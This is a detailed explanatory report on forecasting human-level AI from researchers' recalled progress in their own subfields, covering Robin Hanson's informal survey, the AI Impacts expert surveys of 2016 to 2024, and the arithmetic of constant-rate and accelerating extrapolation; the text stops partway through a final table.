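# Forecasting human-level AI from researchers' recalled progress in their subfields

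## What the method asks and how it turns an answer into a date

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually that of people across most or all kinds of work. One way to make such a forecast is to ask researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own branch of AI has covered since some earlier date, then calculate how long the rest would take at the same pace. The economist Robin Hanson proposed this calculation and began collecting answers in a 2012 blog post, *AI Progress Estimate*. Three large surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022 and 2023, later included nearly the same question. The resulting dates range from a few decades to several centuries ahead, depending on who answered.

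In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2025 journal article on the two later surveys, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues distinguish forecasts based on an explicit model from those based on expert judgment. A model might estimate how much computing power a human-level system would need and when someone could afford it. An expert may give a judgment without calculating anything. Extrapolating from reported progress combines the two, since the researcher judges past progress and simple arithmetic turns that judgment into a date.

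### The direct forecast

Most surveys of AI experts have relied on direct forecasts, in which the expert names a date or a probability. In a typical example, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 for the years by which they saw a 10, a 50 and a 90 percent probability that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000, or tick "never". Among the 170 who replied, the median year for a 50 percent probability was 2040.

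Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that could match or beat an ordinary person in most professions. Later surveys kept the name but made the definition more demanding. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the report on the 2016 survey, defines HLMI as achieved once unaided machines can accomplish "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents to the 2022 and 2023 surveys were told to ignore any respect in which being human is an advantage in itself, as it is for a juror, to consider what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

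Other respondents in the same surveys answered a question about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which every occupation is fully automatable. An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. This question is also about feasibility, so FAOL does not require employers to have adopted the machines.

Researchers date HLMI and FAOL very differently, even though the two are nearly the same event in theory, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The combined forecast in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116. Smaller changes in wording also matter. The combined forecast for HLMI reached 50% at 17 years among respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability, but at 34 years among those asked for the probability within a fixed number of years. Grace,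 Sandkühler and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, and they weight the two equally.

### Why ask about the past

One reason to look for a different question is that the answers shift by decades with the wording. Another is that predictions about AI, as Müller and Bostrom remark, tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so" no matter when one asks. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues mention a long-running study in which political experts also predicted poorly, doing worse than crude statistical extrapolation. They also point out that progress in many technologies, including computer hardware and solar energy, has been fairly regular over long periods, even though nobody could foresee the individual breakthroughs. If AI is similar, its past rate of progress is evidence about its future rate.

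Hanson called his sum an "outside view calculation". An outside view estimates how long a project will take from how long similar work has taken before, while an inside view relies on the project's own plan and how someone imagines the remaining work will go. Suppose a doctoral student has finished two of ten equally long chapters in three years. Going by her outline, she may say the thesis will be ready in eighteen months, but at her pace so far it would take another twelve years. She may have good reasons to expect a faster pace, but they don't change the outside view estimate until she actually finishes chapters faster.

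Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, applied this distinction to expert surveys. She suggested that asking "when will human-level AI arrive?" leads people to take the inside view, on which they tend to badly underestimate how long their projects will take, while asking "how far have we come?" leads them to take the outside view. She offered this as one of several possible explanations for the gap between the two kinds of answer, and noted that people disagreed about which kind to trust more.

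Hanson preferred to ask about past progress. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview with the Berkeley research group where Grace works, he drew on construal-level theory, a psychological theory of how people think about near and distant things. When people consider something distant and abstract, they rely on simple theories, feel confident in them and neglect messy details. When they consider something close at hand, they see the difficulties. For example, people will happily predict that they will have a good marriage, but are much less sure whether their present relationship will work next week. By this reasoning, AI researchers asked about AI in general will think about it as something distant, while those asked about progress on hard problems they have worked on for twenty years will take into account the obstacles that remain. Hanson considered the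 second kind of answer "a more reliable basis for projection", provided that the field keeps working with similar problems, tools, people and incentives. If those conditions change, he said, past experience is no longer relevant.

### The calculation, step by step

The method starts with a subfield, an area of AI research as its researchers define it, such as computer vision or robotic grasping. Hanson wanted people to judge a subfield as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can define it to include only what happened to go well and then report excellent progress.

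Within the subfield, the researcher compares three levels of ability. The wording of the 2016 survey, which appears in AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (the last word abbreviates "human-level AI"), labels them A, B and C. Level A is where the area stood when the respondent started working in it, and level B is where it stands now. Level C is where it would need to be for software to have "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied in this area". The respondent then estimates what share of the way from A to C the area has covered by reaching B. This is the recalled fraction, f:

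f = (B − A) / (C − A)

The respondent gives only the ratio, not separate values for A, B and C, so the same question can go to a roboticist and to a specialist in machine translation. Level A can be above zero. If speech recognition software could already handle spoken digits when a researcher entered the field, that ability is part of A and adds nothing to f. Level C is less demanding than HLMI because it covers only the tasks that the subfield studies, requires machines to roughly match people rather than outperform them, and has no cost requirement.

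The other quantity is the look-back period, T, the number of years over which the researcher judges progress. Hanson fixed it at twenty years, while the later surveys used the number of years the respondent had worked in the area.

A subfield that covered a fraction f in T years moved at an average pace of f/T per year. The fraction still to cover is 1 − f. Dividing what is left by the pace gives the years to go:

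years to go = (1 − f) / (f/T) = T(1 − f)/f

This is constant-rate extrapolation, and the number of years it gives for one person's answer is that person's implied time. AI Impacts calculates the same figure slightly differently, by dividing T by f to get the total time from A to C and then subtracting the T years that have already passed.

If a researcher looks back over twenty years and says that the subfield has come 5 percent of the way, the average pace was a quarter of a percentage point per year. At that pace, the remaining 95 points would take 380 years. If a colleague answers 20 percent for the same period, the pace was one point per year, and the remaining 80 points would take 80 years. The difference of fifteen percentage points between their answers moves the forecast date by 300 years.

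| Recalled fraction (f) | Years to go if T = 20 | Years to go if T = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 | 495 |
| 5% | 380 | 95 |
| 10% | 180 | 45 |
| 20% | 80 | 20 |
| 50% | 20 | 5 |

For a given fraction, the implied time is proportional to the look-back period. An answer of 20 percent implies 80 more years if the researcher has watched the field for twenty years, but 20 if they arrived five years ago. Changes in the fraction matter much more when the fraction is small. With a twenty-year look-back, moving from 5 to 10 percent shortens the implied time by 200 years, while moving from 50 to 55 percent shortens it by less than four. An answer of zero produces no date, because at that pace the subfield would never reach human level. An answer of 100 percent means the subfield has already reached it. AI Impacts left answers of 100 percent or more out of its calculation for the 2016 survey because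 it wanted to know about the subfields that had not yet reached human level.

The implied time runs from the day the researcher answered. An answer of five percent over twenty years, given in 2012, points to the year 2392, which was 372 years away in 2020. Anyone who combines answers from different years therefore has to count them all from a common date, and AI Impacts used 2020.

To combine the many implied times into one date for AI as a whole, AI Impacts took the median, the value with half of the answers below it and half above. If five researchers gave the five answers in the table's T = 20 column, the median would be 180 years. The mean would be much higher, at 528 years, almost entirely because one researcher said 1 percent.

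Direct forecasts usually include probabilities, so surveys can report a year for a 10 percent chance as well as one for even odds. Constant-rate extrapolation gives a single number per person. The spread of those numbers shows how much people disagree, not how unsure each person is. When AI Impacts asked Hanson about his own timeline in 2019, he acknowledged that his estimate does not directly address the probability of an early surprise.

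### Four assumptions

Converting a recalled fraction into a date for human-level AI requires four assumptions. AI Impacts states two of them, that progress continues at a constant pace and that results for subfields can be extended to AI as a whole. The other two are implicit in the arithmetic.

1. The fraction is accurate. The researcher remembers level A correctly, sees level B as it is, and has a sound idea of level C, which in most subfields nobody has yet observed.

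2. The pace stays constant. In each future year the subfield gains as many percentage points as it gained in an average year of the look-back period. The formula contains only the average, so a subfield that made all its progress in the last two years gets the same date as one that advanced steadily for twenty.

3. Equal steps on the scale take equal time. A percentage point near level C has to be the same amount of work as a percentage point near level A. This is a matter of how people count progress, and it can fail even if researchers work exactly as hard and as well as before. A mountaineer who measures a climb by altitude and one who measures it by hours of effort can both be right about where they are and still disagree about whether they are halfway.

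4. Subfield results add up to human-level AI. Every answer concerns one area and the tasks that people study in it. To get a date for AI in general, someone has to decide how many subfields must reach level C, and which ones. By using the median, AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI arrives when the middle subfield does, with half of the others still short of the human level.

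## Robin Hanson's informal survey, 2012 to 2017

Hanson was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, first at Lockheed and then at NASA's Ames Research Center, before he turned to economics. He worked on reasoning with probabilities, which many people in AI still considered foreign to their field. When he presented a paper on it at the main international AI conference in 1991, someone in the audience asked, "How can this be AI, since it uses math?" Specialists in probability had founded their own conference, Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), and Hanson returned to it in August 2012 to present a paper on prediction markets.

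By then probability had become an accepted part of AI, and the talks prompted Hanson to look back on the 21 years since his own paper. The demonstration that impressed him most was of a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges rated the sentence as true in 26.7 percent of the 2,247 video-sentence pairs, and as describing a salient event in only 7.9 percent. Hanson thought this was a good result on a very hard problem, and that the field was making steady progress but had a long way to go.

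He guessed that the probability-related areas he knew best had come 5 to 10 percent of the way to human-level abilities in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. He thought one could even say progress had slowed over thirty years, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book on probabilistic reasoning had been such a big advance. The book came out four years before Hanson's look-back period began, so it did not count toward the 5 to 10 percent.

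Hanson asked a few other people at UAI who had been in the field for twenty years the same question, and they roughly agreed with him. He suggested that someone survey senior experts in other areas of AI. Over the next five years, he asked some of these experts himself when he met them and added their answers to the end of his post.

### The answers

The table lists the answers in the order Hanson added them. The last column assumes a constant pace and a twenty-year look-back period, and counts the remaining time from 2020.

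| Person | Area | Year | Recalled fraction | Change of pace | Years to go from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few UAI attendees | Probability-related AI | 2012 | 5–10% | None noticeable | 172–372 |
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | None noticeable | 372 |
| Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 2012 | 10% | None noticeable | 172 |
| Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | 2013 | Less than 1% | Not reported | Over 1,973 |
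| Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 2013 | 20% | Not reported | 73 |
| Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | 2013 | Past human level 20 years earlier | Not reported | – |
| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | 2014 | Less than 1% | Faster | Over 1,974 |
| Peter Norvig | Language, speech and search | 2014 | No figure given | Not reported | – |
| Timothy Meese | Early vision in humans | 2014 | About 5% | Slower | 374 |
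| Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 2015 | 10% | Slower | 175 |
| Margaret Boden | No particular subfield | 2015 | 5% | Not reported | 375 |
| David Kelley | Big data analysis | 2015 | 5% | Faster, in the last 2–3 years only | 375 |
| Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | 2016 | At human level 20 years earlier, now beyond it | Not reported | – |
| Henry Kautz | Language | 2016 | 10% | Faster in the last five years | 176 |
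| Jeff Legault | Robotics | 2016 | 5% | Faster, in the last five years only | 376 |
| Thore Husfeldt | Explanations that people can understand | 2017 | Less than 0.5% | Not reported | Over 3,977 |

Norvig's answer is the only one that does not fit the scale. He told Hanson that he agreed with both Cardie and Faltings. He said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, while deeper question answering still had far to go. He added that machines searching for a relevant fact or page had far surpassed people in recall (the share of the relevant material they find) and did fairly well in precision (the share of what they find that is relevant).

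Of the other fifteen answers, nine lie between 5 and 10 percent. The rest range from less than half a percent to fields that had already reached human level, and researchers in neighbouring areas sometimes disagreed sharply. Faltings and Kautz both said that constraint satisfaction, the problem of finding values that meet many conditions at once, had reached human level two decades earlier. Rossi, an expert in constraint reasoning, said that her area had come 10 percent of the way and was slowing down. They may have had different tasks in mind. A computer can fill in a school timetable faster than any person once someone has written down the conditions, but finding out those conditions from thirty teachers is a much harder job.

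Researchers disagree less about language and robotics, but the differences still change the dates a great deal. Counting from 2020, Cardie's 20 percent for language leaves 73 years to go, and Kautz's 10 percent leaves 176. Legault's 5 percent for robotics leaves 376 years, while Dollar's answer for grasping, a narrower problem, leaves nearly two thousand years or more.

### The twenty-year rule

Hanson wanted respondents who had been in their field for at least twenty years, and he explained why in the 2019 interview with AI Impacts. In the 1960s, he said, researchers thought that a machine that could play chess could surely do anything, because they did not appreciate how wide the range of tasks was. A newcomer might make the same mistake about AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. Someone with long experience can list the simplifying assumptions that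 made Go easier than most problems outside a game.

Hanson's other rule is that people judge a field by its definition of twenty years earlier. Without it, the field comes to mean only the parts that succeeded. Suppose that researchers in 1993 saw their area as ten equally important problems. By 2013, two are 90 percent solved and have become a busy specialty with its own name, while the other eight are only 5 percent solved and most people have given up on them. Members of the new specialty would report 90 percent progress, which leaves about two years of work at a constant pace, while someone who counted all ten problems would report 22 percent, which leaves 71 years.

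*AGI Timelines* (2016), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, points out a drawback of the rule. Changes in a research field over twenty years partly reflect fashion, but they also reflect increased wisdom. AI was immature in the 1990s, so many of the subfields that people recognised then may have been dead ends, and the old definition still counts them. The post's example is genetic algorithms, which search for solutions by imitating natural selection and which looked fairly obsolete beside neural networks by 2016. Slow progress on a method may not matter once a better method replaces it, but if a subfield is a set of tasks, such as seeing or understanding language, somebody still has to solve them.

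Hanson's list includes both methods and tasks. Knowledge representation is closer to a method, or at least to a view of what an intelligent system needs, while grasping is clearly a task. *AGI Timelines* finds fairly similar results for the two kinds and concludes that the median is "somewhat plausible" as a guide.

Hanson first wrote down the rule about old definitions in October 2013, in the same update as the answers from Hall, Cardie and Faltings. He called it a clarification, so he may have had it in mind from the start, but he did not record whether he had explained it to the people he asked earlier.

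### From "at least a century" to 372 years

In the 2012 post, Hanson suspected that 5 to 10 percent was typical. If so, he concluded, human-level AI was probably "at least a century" away, and possibly many centuries, unless the pace changed. Extrapolating from those figures gives 180 to 380 years, so his lower bound of a century allowed for progress nearly twice as fast as the 10 percent figure implies.

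Hanson relied more on the estimate in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, whose premise is that brain emulations, or ems, will arrive before anyone reaches human-level AI by the usual methods. An em is software that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain, and Hanson expected ems within roughly a century. He wrote that, at the pace researchers had seen in their subfields over the last twenty years, half of the subfields would reach human level in about two to four centuries. He thought a broadly capable AI would probably take longer still, since it would need human-level abilities in most subfields.

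At a constant pace, covering 5 to 10 percent of the distance in twenty years implies two to four centuries for the whole distance (20/0.10 = 200 and 20/0.05 = 400), including the twenty years already past. By the end of 2015, eleven more people had answered Hanson since the UAI conference, six of them within that range. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a blog post defending the book, he gave the same two to four centuries for the "typical" subfield and converted them into doublings of the world economy.

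AI Impacts later calculated a median from the full list and got 372 years from 2020. This is exactly what an answer of 5 percent given in 2012 produces, after subtracting the 20 years of the look-back period and the 8 years from 2012 to 2020:

20/0.05 − 20 − 8 = 372

Mitchell gave that answer, which is the median of the fifteen usable answers. This counts the UAI attendees' answer as 7.5 percent and ranks the two answers from constraint satisfaction lowest, because those fields had already reached human level. Without those two answers, the median is 374.

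The median looks more exact than it is. Five people said 5 percent, and because they answered in different years, their remaining times run from 372 to 376 years. The next shortest time, about 239 years, came from "a few" UAI attendees who share a single row. If there were three of them and each had a row, the median would drop to 239. A researcher's choice of a round number matters just as much. If Mitchell had said 4 percent instead of 5, her answer would have implied 472 years, and 7 percent would have implied 258. All of these figures are still several times longer than the direct forecasts of the same period, most of which put even odds on human-level AI by the middle of the century.

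### Reports of a changing pace

Hanson also asked whether progress had been speeding up. AI Impacts counts four respondents who said it was (Dollar, Kelley, Kautz and Legault), three who saw no change (Mitchell, Shanahan and the UAI attendees, counted as one) and two who said it was slowing down (Meese and Rossi). The other six gave no answer, possibly because Hanson didn't ask them. The "44%" who reported acceleration in AI Impacts' summary are therefore four of the nine who answered, or 27% of all fifteen respondents.

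An older summary, which opens AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), states that only one respondent, in the slowest-moving subfield, observed acceleration, but the table on the same page marks four. When AI Impacts first published the page on 29 December 2014, Dollar was the only person on Hanson's list who had reported acceleration. *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), which AI Impacts published twelve days later, gives the count as one in six, which matches Hanson's list after he added Rossi's answer on 4 January. Kelley, Kautz and Legault gave their answers between July 2015 and July 2016. AI Impacts added them to the table but did not update the opening sentence.

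In 2012, everyone who commented on the pace of progress called it steady. From July 2015 on, all three people who commented reported acceleration over the previous two to five years, which puts its start between 2011 and 2013. The people Hanson asked in 2012 could hardly have noticed a change that was only starting. But these are only three people, each from a different area, and they may have been more inclined to see acceleration than the people he asked earlier.

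*AGI Timelines* criticises Hanson for playing down his experts' disagreement about whether progress was steady, accelerating or decelerating. The disagreement does not affect the median of 372 years, because the calculation uses only the fraction. Kelley, who saw recent acceleration, and Meese, who saw a slowdown, both put the fraction at about 5 percent, so the implied time for each is 380 years.

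### The sample

The list names fourteen people, plus the unnamed group at UAI. Hanson met them through his work and travel. He spoke to Mitchell at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, and to Shanahan at a conference on artificial general intelligence. Hall, Cardie and Faltings were at a workshop on social computing, Norvig had come to one of Hanson's talks, and others were at private or closed meetings. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasts in 2016 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, gave "people Robin Hanson happened to ask" as an example of a survey group chosen without objective criteria. Hanson did not list people who declined to answer, so the response rate can't be calculated.

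Hanson asked the question in conversation over several years, without fixed wording. AI Impacts notes that it "is probably not consistent", and the answers support this. Boden did not discuss a particular subfield. Meese studies human vision, where progress could mean better seeing machines or a better understanding of how people see. Husfeldt's entry gives a fraction but no period, so the twenty years in the table are an assumption.

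Talking with Hanson may also have influenced the answers. He had published his own estimate of 5 to 10 percent before he asked anyone outside UAI, and most of the later answers fell within that range. Grace suggested that he might inspire "modesty or agreement" in the people he talks to. She also considered that such a small sample might by chance have drawn on slow subfields or researchers who are hard to impress. According to *AGI Timelines*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objected in his review of *The Age of Em* that Hanson had passed over surveys with validated techniques in favour of an informal one that better fitted his biases.

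However, people tend to be optimistic about their own projects, and those who choose a field often believed in it to begin with. AI Impacts therefore expects specialists to be especially biased toward optimism when reporting on their own areas, though less so when the question is about the past. This bias would make the recalled fractions too high and the implied times too short, so it cannot explain why the times implied by Hanson's survey were so long.

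The choice of areas is harder to defend. During these years deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, was becoming the dominant method in speech recognition, computer vision and then language. Hanson's list has no entry for neural networks or for machine learning as a whole. Norvig's remarks on speech and translation come closest, but they contain no fraction. Hanson required twenty years' experience, which made this gap more likely because it excluded anyone who had moved into neural networks when the networks began to work well. The list does include analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which a survey confined to machine learning would miss.

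Grace concluded in January 2015 that it would be worth finding out whether the long times came from the kind of question Hanson asked or from how few people he asked and how casually. That required asking many more researchers his question in the same words.

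## The same question in the large surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023

In 2016 Grace and her colleagues put Hanson's question to more than a hundred machine learning researchers in the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI. They did not know how much a question's wording would affect the answers, so they asked about human-level AI in three ways. Some respondents forecast HLMI directly, some forecast full automation of labor, and some reported how far their own subfield had come. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) describes all three in full. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2022 and 2023, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all of the questions as identical in all three years.

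### Who answered

The organisers wrote to people who had published at leading AI venues the year before each survey. The 2016 figures in the table come from Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, and the others from Grace and colleagues.

| Survey | Authors invited | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Those with a 2015 paper at NIPS or ICML | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | A random half of those with a 2021 paper at NeurIPS or ICML | 738 | 17% |
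| 2023 | Those with a 2022 paper at NeurIPS, ICML or four other venues | 2,778 | 15% |

NIPS, which changed its name to NeurIPS in 2018, and ICML are the leading conferences on machine learning. The 2023 survey also drew on three other conferences and a journal, which brought in a wider range of specialties. All these respondents had recently published research, most of them in machine learning. The surveys did not require twenty years of experience or give respondents an estimate of 5 to 10 percent.

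The organisers of the 2023 survey wanted to avoid a sample made up of people with strong opinions about the subject, so they described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and paid each respondent $50. This seems to have worked, since only 7.6 percent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when something like HLMI would arrive. Most of the direct forecasts therefore come from people with no special interest in the date, although all of them have some experience of progress in their own area.

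To check whether respondents were unusual, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. The share of people working in industry was 61 percent as large among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to reply as the average person invited. The shortage of senior people probably shortens the implied times, because in 2016 the answers of people with more years in their area implied later dates.

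Nobody answered the whole questionnaire, because the organisers sent most questions to a randomly chosen 5 to 50 percent of respondents, as Grace explains in her *FAQ* (2025). This let them cover more topics without making the survey longer. It is also why the fraction question in 2016 has only 111 answers from 352 respondents. In 2023, an average of 96 percent of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, although some critics took such low counts to mean that people were skipping questions.

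### The wording

Respondents who received the questions about past progress first named the AI area they had worked in longest and said for how many years. They then gave the recalled fraction for that area as a percentage. Finally, they divided their time in the area into halves and answered the half-career question: "In which half was the rate of progress in your area higher?" They could choose the first half, the second half or "about the same".

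All survey respondents saw the same text, unlike the people Hanson spoke to, but the instructions did not include his rule about judging a field by its old definition. If Hanson was right about how people recall progress, omitting the rule would raise the reported fractions and shorten the implied times to human-level AI.

Respondents also chose how broad an area to name. In 2016 they named 42 areas, from speech recognition and robotics to machine learning as a whole.

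### The implied times

For the 2016 survey, AI Impacts left out four of the 111 answers because the respondents put the area at or beyond human level. The median implied time for the other 107 was 36 years from 2020, or 40 years from the survey, which points to 2056. Counting the four excluded answers as zero years to go would have made little difference, moving the median by only two places in the ranking. Four of the 107 implied times were over 1,000 years.

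The same calculation had given 372 years for Hanson's list. His long times must therefore have come from something other than asking about past progress, such as the people and areas he happened to choose, the way he talked to them, or the twenty-year rule.

According to Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, the median respondent in 2016 had worked in the area for six years. Someone with six years' experience has an implied time of 40 years if they say that the area has come 13 percent of the way:

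6/0.13 − 6 ≈ 40

Thirteen percent in six years is a little over two percentage points per year. The typical answer on Hanson's list was 5 percent in twenty years, so the newer pace is nearly nine times as fast. The newer respondents reported more progress over a much shorter period.

In 2023 the median implied time was 19 years, which points to 2042. By then respondents had worked in their area for a median of five years, and someone with five years' experience who answers about 21 percent gets an implied time of 19 years.

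Grace and colleagues excluded three answers in 2023 because they were below 0 or above 100 percent. Another three people answered zero, which would have meant dividing by zero, so the researchers used a number slightly above zero instead. This gives those three people implied times of billions of years, but the median would be the same if their times were merely very long. Any answers of exactly 100 percent stayed in and counted as zero years to go. AI Impacts had dropped such answers in 2016, so the 2023 median may be slightly lower than under the old rule.

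If every area had kept the pace that people reported in 2016, 33 of the 40 years would still have been left in 2023. The actual median was 14 years shorter than that. Faster progress is an obvious explanation, but the change in respondents may also have contributed, since they were different people and came from six venues instead of two. The new venues probably made little difference. When Grace and colleagues compared respondents who had published at the two original conferences with those who had not, the two groups' dates for even odds of HLMI differed by about three months. However, that comparison covered direct forecasts, not the fractions.

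### Faster in the second half

In all three surveys, most respondents said their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it: 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. Another 10%, 18% and 17% said the first half had been faster, and about a quarter each time saw no difference. A table in the 2016 paper gives different figures for that year, 65% and 11%.

Grace and colleagues take these answers to suggest that AI progress has accelerated over the respondents' careers, but those careers were short. The typical respondent in 2016 had spent six years in the area, and so was comparing 2010–2013 with 2013–2016. The typical respondent in 2023 was comparing 2018 to early 2021 with the next two and a half years, which included the release of ChatGPT. The two were describing different accelerations, because the second entered the area after the first had answered.

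If each new group of respondents says progress was faster in the last few years than in the few before, the simplest explanation is that progress has kept speeding up, but people might give this answer in any period if recent advances are easier to remember. The half-career question also doesn't measure the size of the change, since respondents would tick "the second half" whether they thought the pace had tripled or risen by a tenth.

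### Agreement with the direct forecasts

AI Impacts pointed out that the median implied time in 2016 exactly matched the median direct forecast for HLMI. The table compares the two methods. All times are in years from the survey, and the direct forecasts give the time until a 50% chance.

| Survey | Median implied time | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, median of individual answers | 40 | 40 | 90 |
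| 2016, combined forecast | 40 | 45 | 122 |
| 2023, combined forecast | 19 | 24 | 93 |

The first row includes only respondents who answered in years. Others gave the chance of HLMI within 40 years, and their median answer was 30 percent, which puts a 50 percent chance more than 40 years away. To combine the forecasts, the researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's three pairs of years and probabilities, average the curves, and find the year when the average reaches 50 percent. In 2016 this added five years to the HLMI forecast. The exact match at 40 years therefore depends on which question format and which method of combining answers are used.

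Even so, the rough agreement counts against the possibility Grace raised in 2015, that direct forecasts are short because people take the inside view. If that explained the difference between Hanson's results and other surveys, the times implied by reported progress should have been much longer than the HLMI forecasts. They were equal or slightly shorter in 2016 and five years shorter in 2023, so the HLMI forecasts were no more optimistic than the progress researchers reported in their own areas.

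The two results do not independently confirm each other, because they come from the same community at the same moment, and a general mood of optimism could shorten both estimates. The medians can also agree even if many individuals' two answers do not. Suppose three researchers have implied times of 5, 40 and 200 years, and directly forecast HLMI in 150, 40 and 10 years, respectively. Both medians are 40 years, although the first and third researchers' answers differ by more than a century.

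The match also depends on how experienced the respondents are. Grace and colleagues compared about 200 respondents to the 2023 survey and found that time in the field had no significant effect on direct forecasts for HLMI. But in the 2016 survey, implied times rose steeply with experience. A survey of more experienced researchers could therefore have produced about the same HLMI forecast but a far longer implied time.

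The two methods also have different targets. Level C is less demanding than HLMI, and only half of the respondents' areas would have reached Level C at the median implied time, so HLMI should come later. For the delay to be five years, the slower half of the areas would have to catch up very quickly after the faster half, and tasks outside every area would have to add no further delay.

### Every task or every job

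The forecasts for full automation of labor (FAOL) make the agreement look much weaker. The combined forecast for FAOL was later than the one for HLMI by 77 years in 2016, 104 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023. Different people answered the two questions, according to *ai impacts 2023 expert survey on progress in ai*, a summary on the forum LessWrong. But the organisers assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had much the same opinions, and the gap must come mostly from the questions themselves.

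The effect was large in the 2016 survey. The median respondent asked about HLMI gave it a 10 percent chance of arriving within twenty years, while the median respondent asked about FAOL gave it 0.01 percent. The median time to a 50 percent chance was 40 years for HLMI but 50 years for automating the job of AI researcher, even though AI research is one of the tasks that HLMI would have to do.

Grace and colleagues do not know the reason, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL question came at the end of a series, after respondents had estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople, AI researchers and an occupation they had named as likely to be among the last automated. People who have just thought about what a robot surgeon would need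 to do may well be more cautious than people who have only read the words "every task". Answers within the series were also inconsistent. In 2016 the median time to a 50% chance of automation was 100 years for the occupation people had named but 90 years for all occupations, even though all occupations include the named one.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, offers the simpler explanation that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability. Deployment would take longer, but both questions were about feasibility.

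Hanson argues that people see more difficulties in things they know well. This fits the FAOL answers better than the answers about past progress. Respondents gave much later forecasts when they had to think about particular jobs, but in the 2023 survey they gave the shortest times when they thought about their own research area, which they knew best. This may be because they had met few lasting difficulties in five years of working in a fast-moving area.

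We therefore can't use the direct forecasts to tell whether the implied times are right. In 2023 the extrapolated date was within five years of the direct forecast for HLMI but 74 years earlier than the one for FAOL, which is nearly the same event. If AI Impacts had asked only about occupations, the same fractions would have looked far too optimistic.

### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts ran the survey a fourth time in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the organisers invited 19,874 researchers from the same six venues and that 2,052 (10 percent) replied. They analysed the answers of 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because these companies have been publishing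 less and less at such venues.

The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, five years earlier than in 2023, and of FAOL by 2098, narrowing the gap between them to 56 years. Constant-rate extrapolation had also given 2042 in 2023. Grace writes that the questions have been almost identical every year, so some respondents probably estimated a fraction again, but Portfolio gives no result for that question.

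## How acceleration and deceleration change the answer

Constant-rate extrapolation ignores the acceleration that most respondents in the large surveys reported. Grace and colleagues conclude that their projections "should tend to be overestimates", but they don't estimate by how much. The formulas below extend the calculation to a changing pace. These formulas and the resulting numbers are this report's own arithmetic, not survey results.

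### A pace that rises by the same percentage every year

The half-career ratio, r, is a subfield's progress in the second half of the look-back period divided by its progress in the first half. Suppose a researcher looks back over twenty years, says that the subfield has come 5 percent of the way, and thinks it made twice as much progress in the second decade as in the first. Then r = 2, and the subfield covered about 1.7 percentage points in the first decade and 3.3 in the second. If the pace keeps doubling every ten years, the subfield will cover 6.7, 13.3, 26.7 and 53.3 points in the next four decades. The total will reach 25 percent after two more decades, 52 percent after three, and 100 percent after about 39 years, compared with 380 years at a constant pace.

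The same reasoning works for any values of f, T and r. If the pace grows continuously at a rate g, then t years after the start of the look-back period it is v·e^(gt), where v is the initial pace and e is about 2.718.

1. Adding up the pace from the start to year t gives the progress made by then:

   P(t) = (v/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

2. The second half of the look-back period begins T/2 years after the first. At every moment in it, the pace is e^(gT/2) times what it was at the matching moment in the first half, so r = e^(gT/2). Taking natural logarithms (ln) gives g = 2 ln r / T.

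3. At the end of the look-back period, progress equals the recalled fraction. Since e^(gT) = r², this means that f = (v/g)(r² − 1), or v/g = f/(r² − 1).

4. The subfield reaches human level at the time t* when P(t*) = 1. Putting in the values of g and v/g and solving for t* gives

   t* = [T/(2 ln r)] · ln(1 + (r² − 1)/f)

The time t* is measured from the start of the look-back period, so the years still to go are t* − T. With T = 20, f = 0.05 and r = 2, t* is 14.43 × ln 61, or 59.3 years, which leaves 39.3. At r = 1 the formula gives 0/0, but t* approaches T/f, the constant-rate answer, as r approaches 1.

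The table shows the years to go for a look-back period of twenty years.

| Recalled fraction (f) | r = 0.9 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 | r = 1.25 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Never | 1,980 | 304 | 161 | 62 |
| 5% | Never | 380 | 153 | 92 | 39 |
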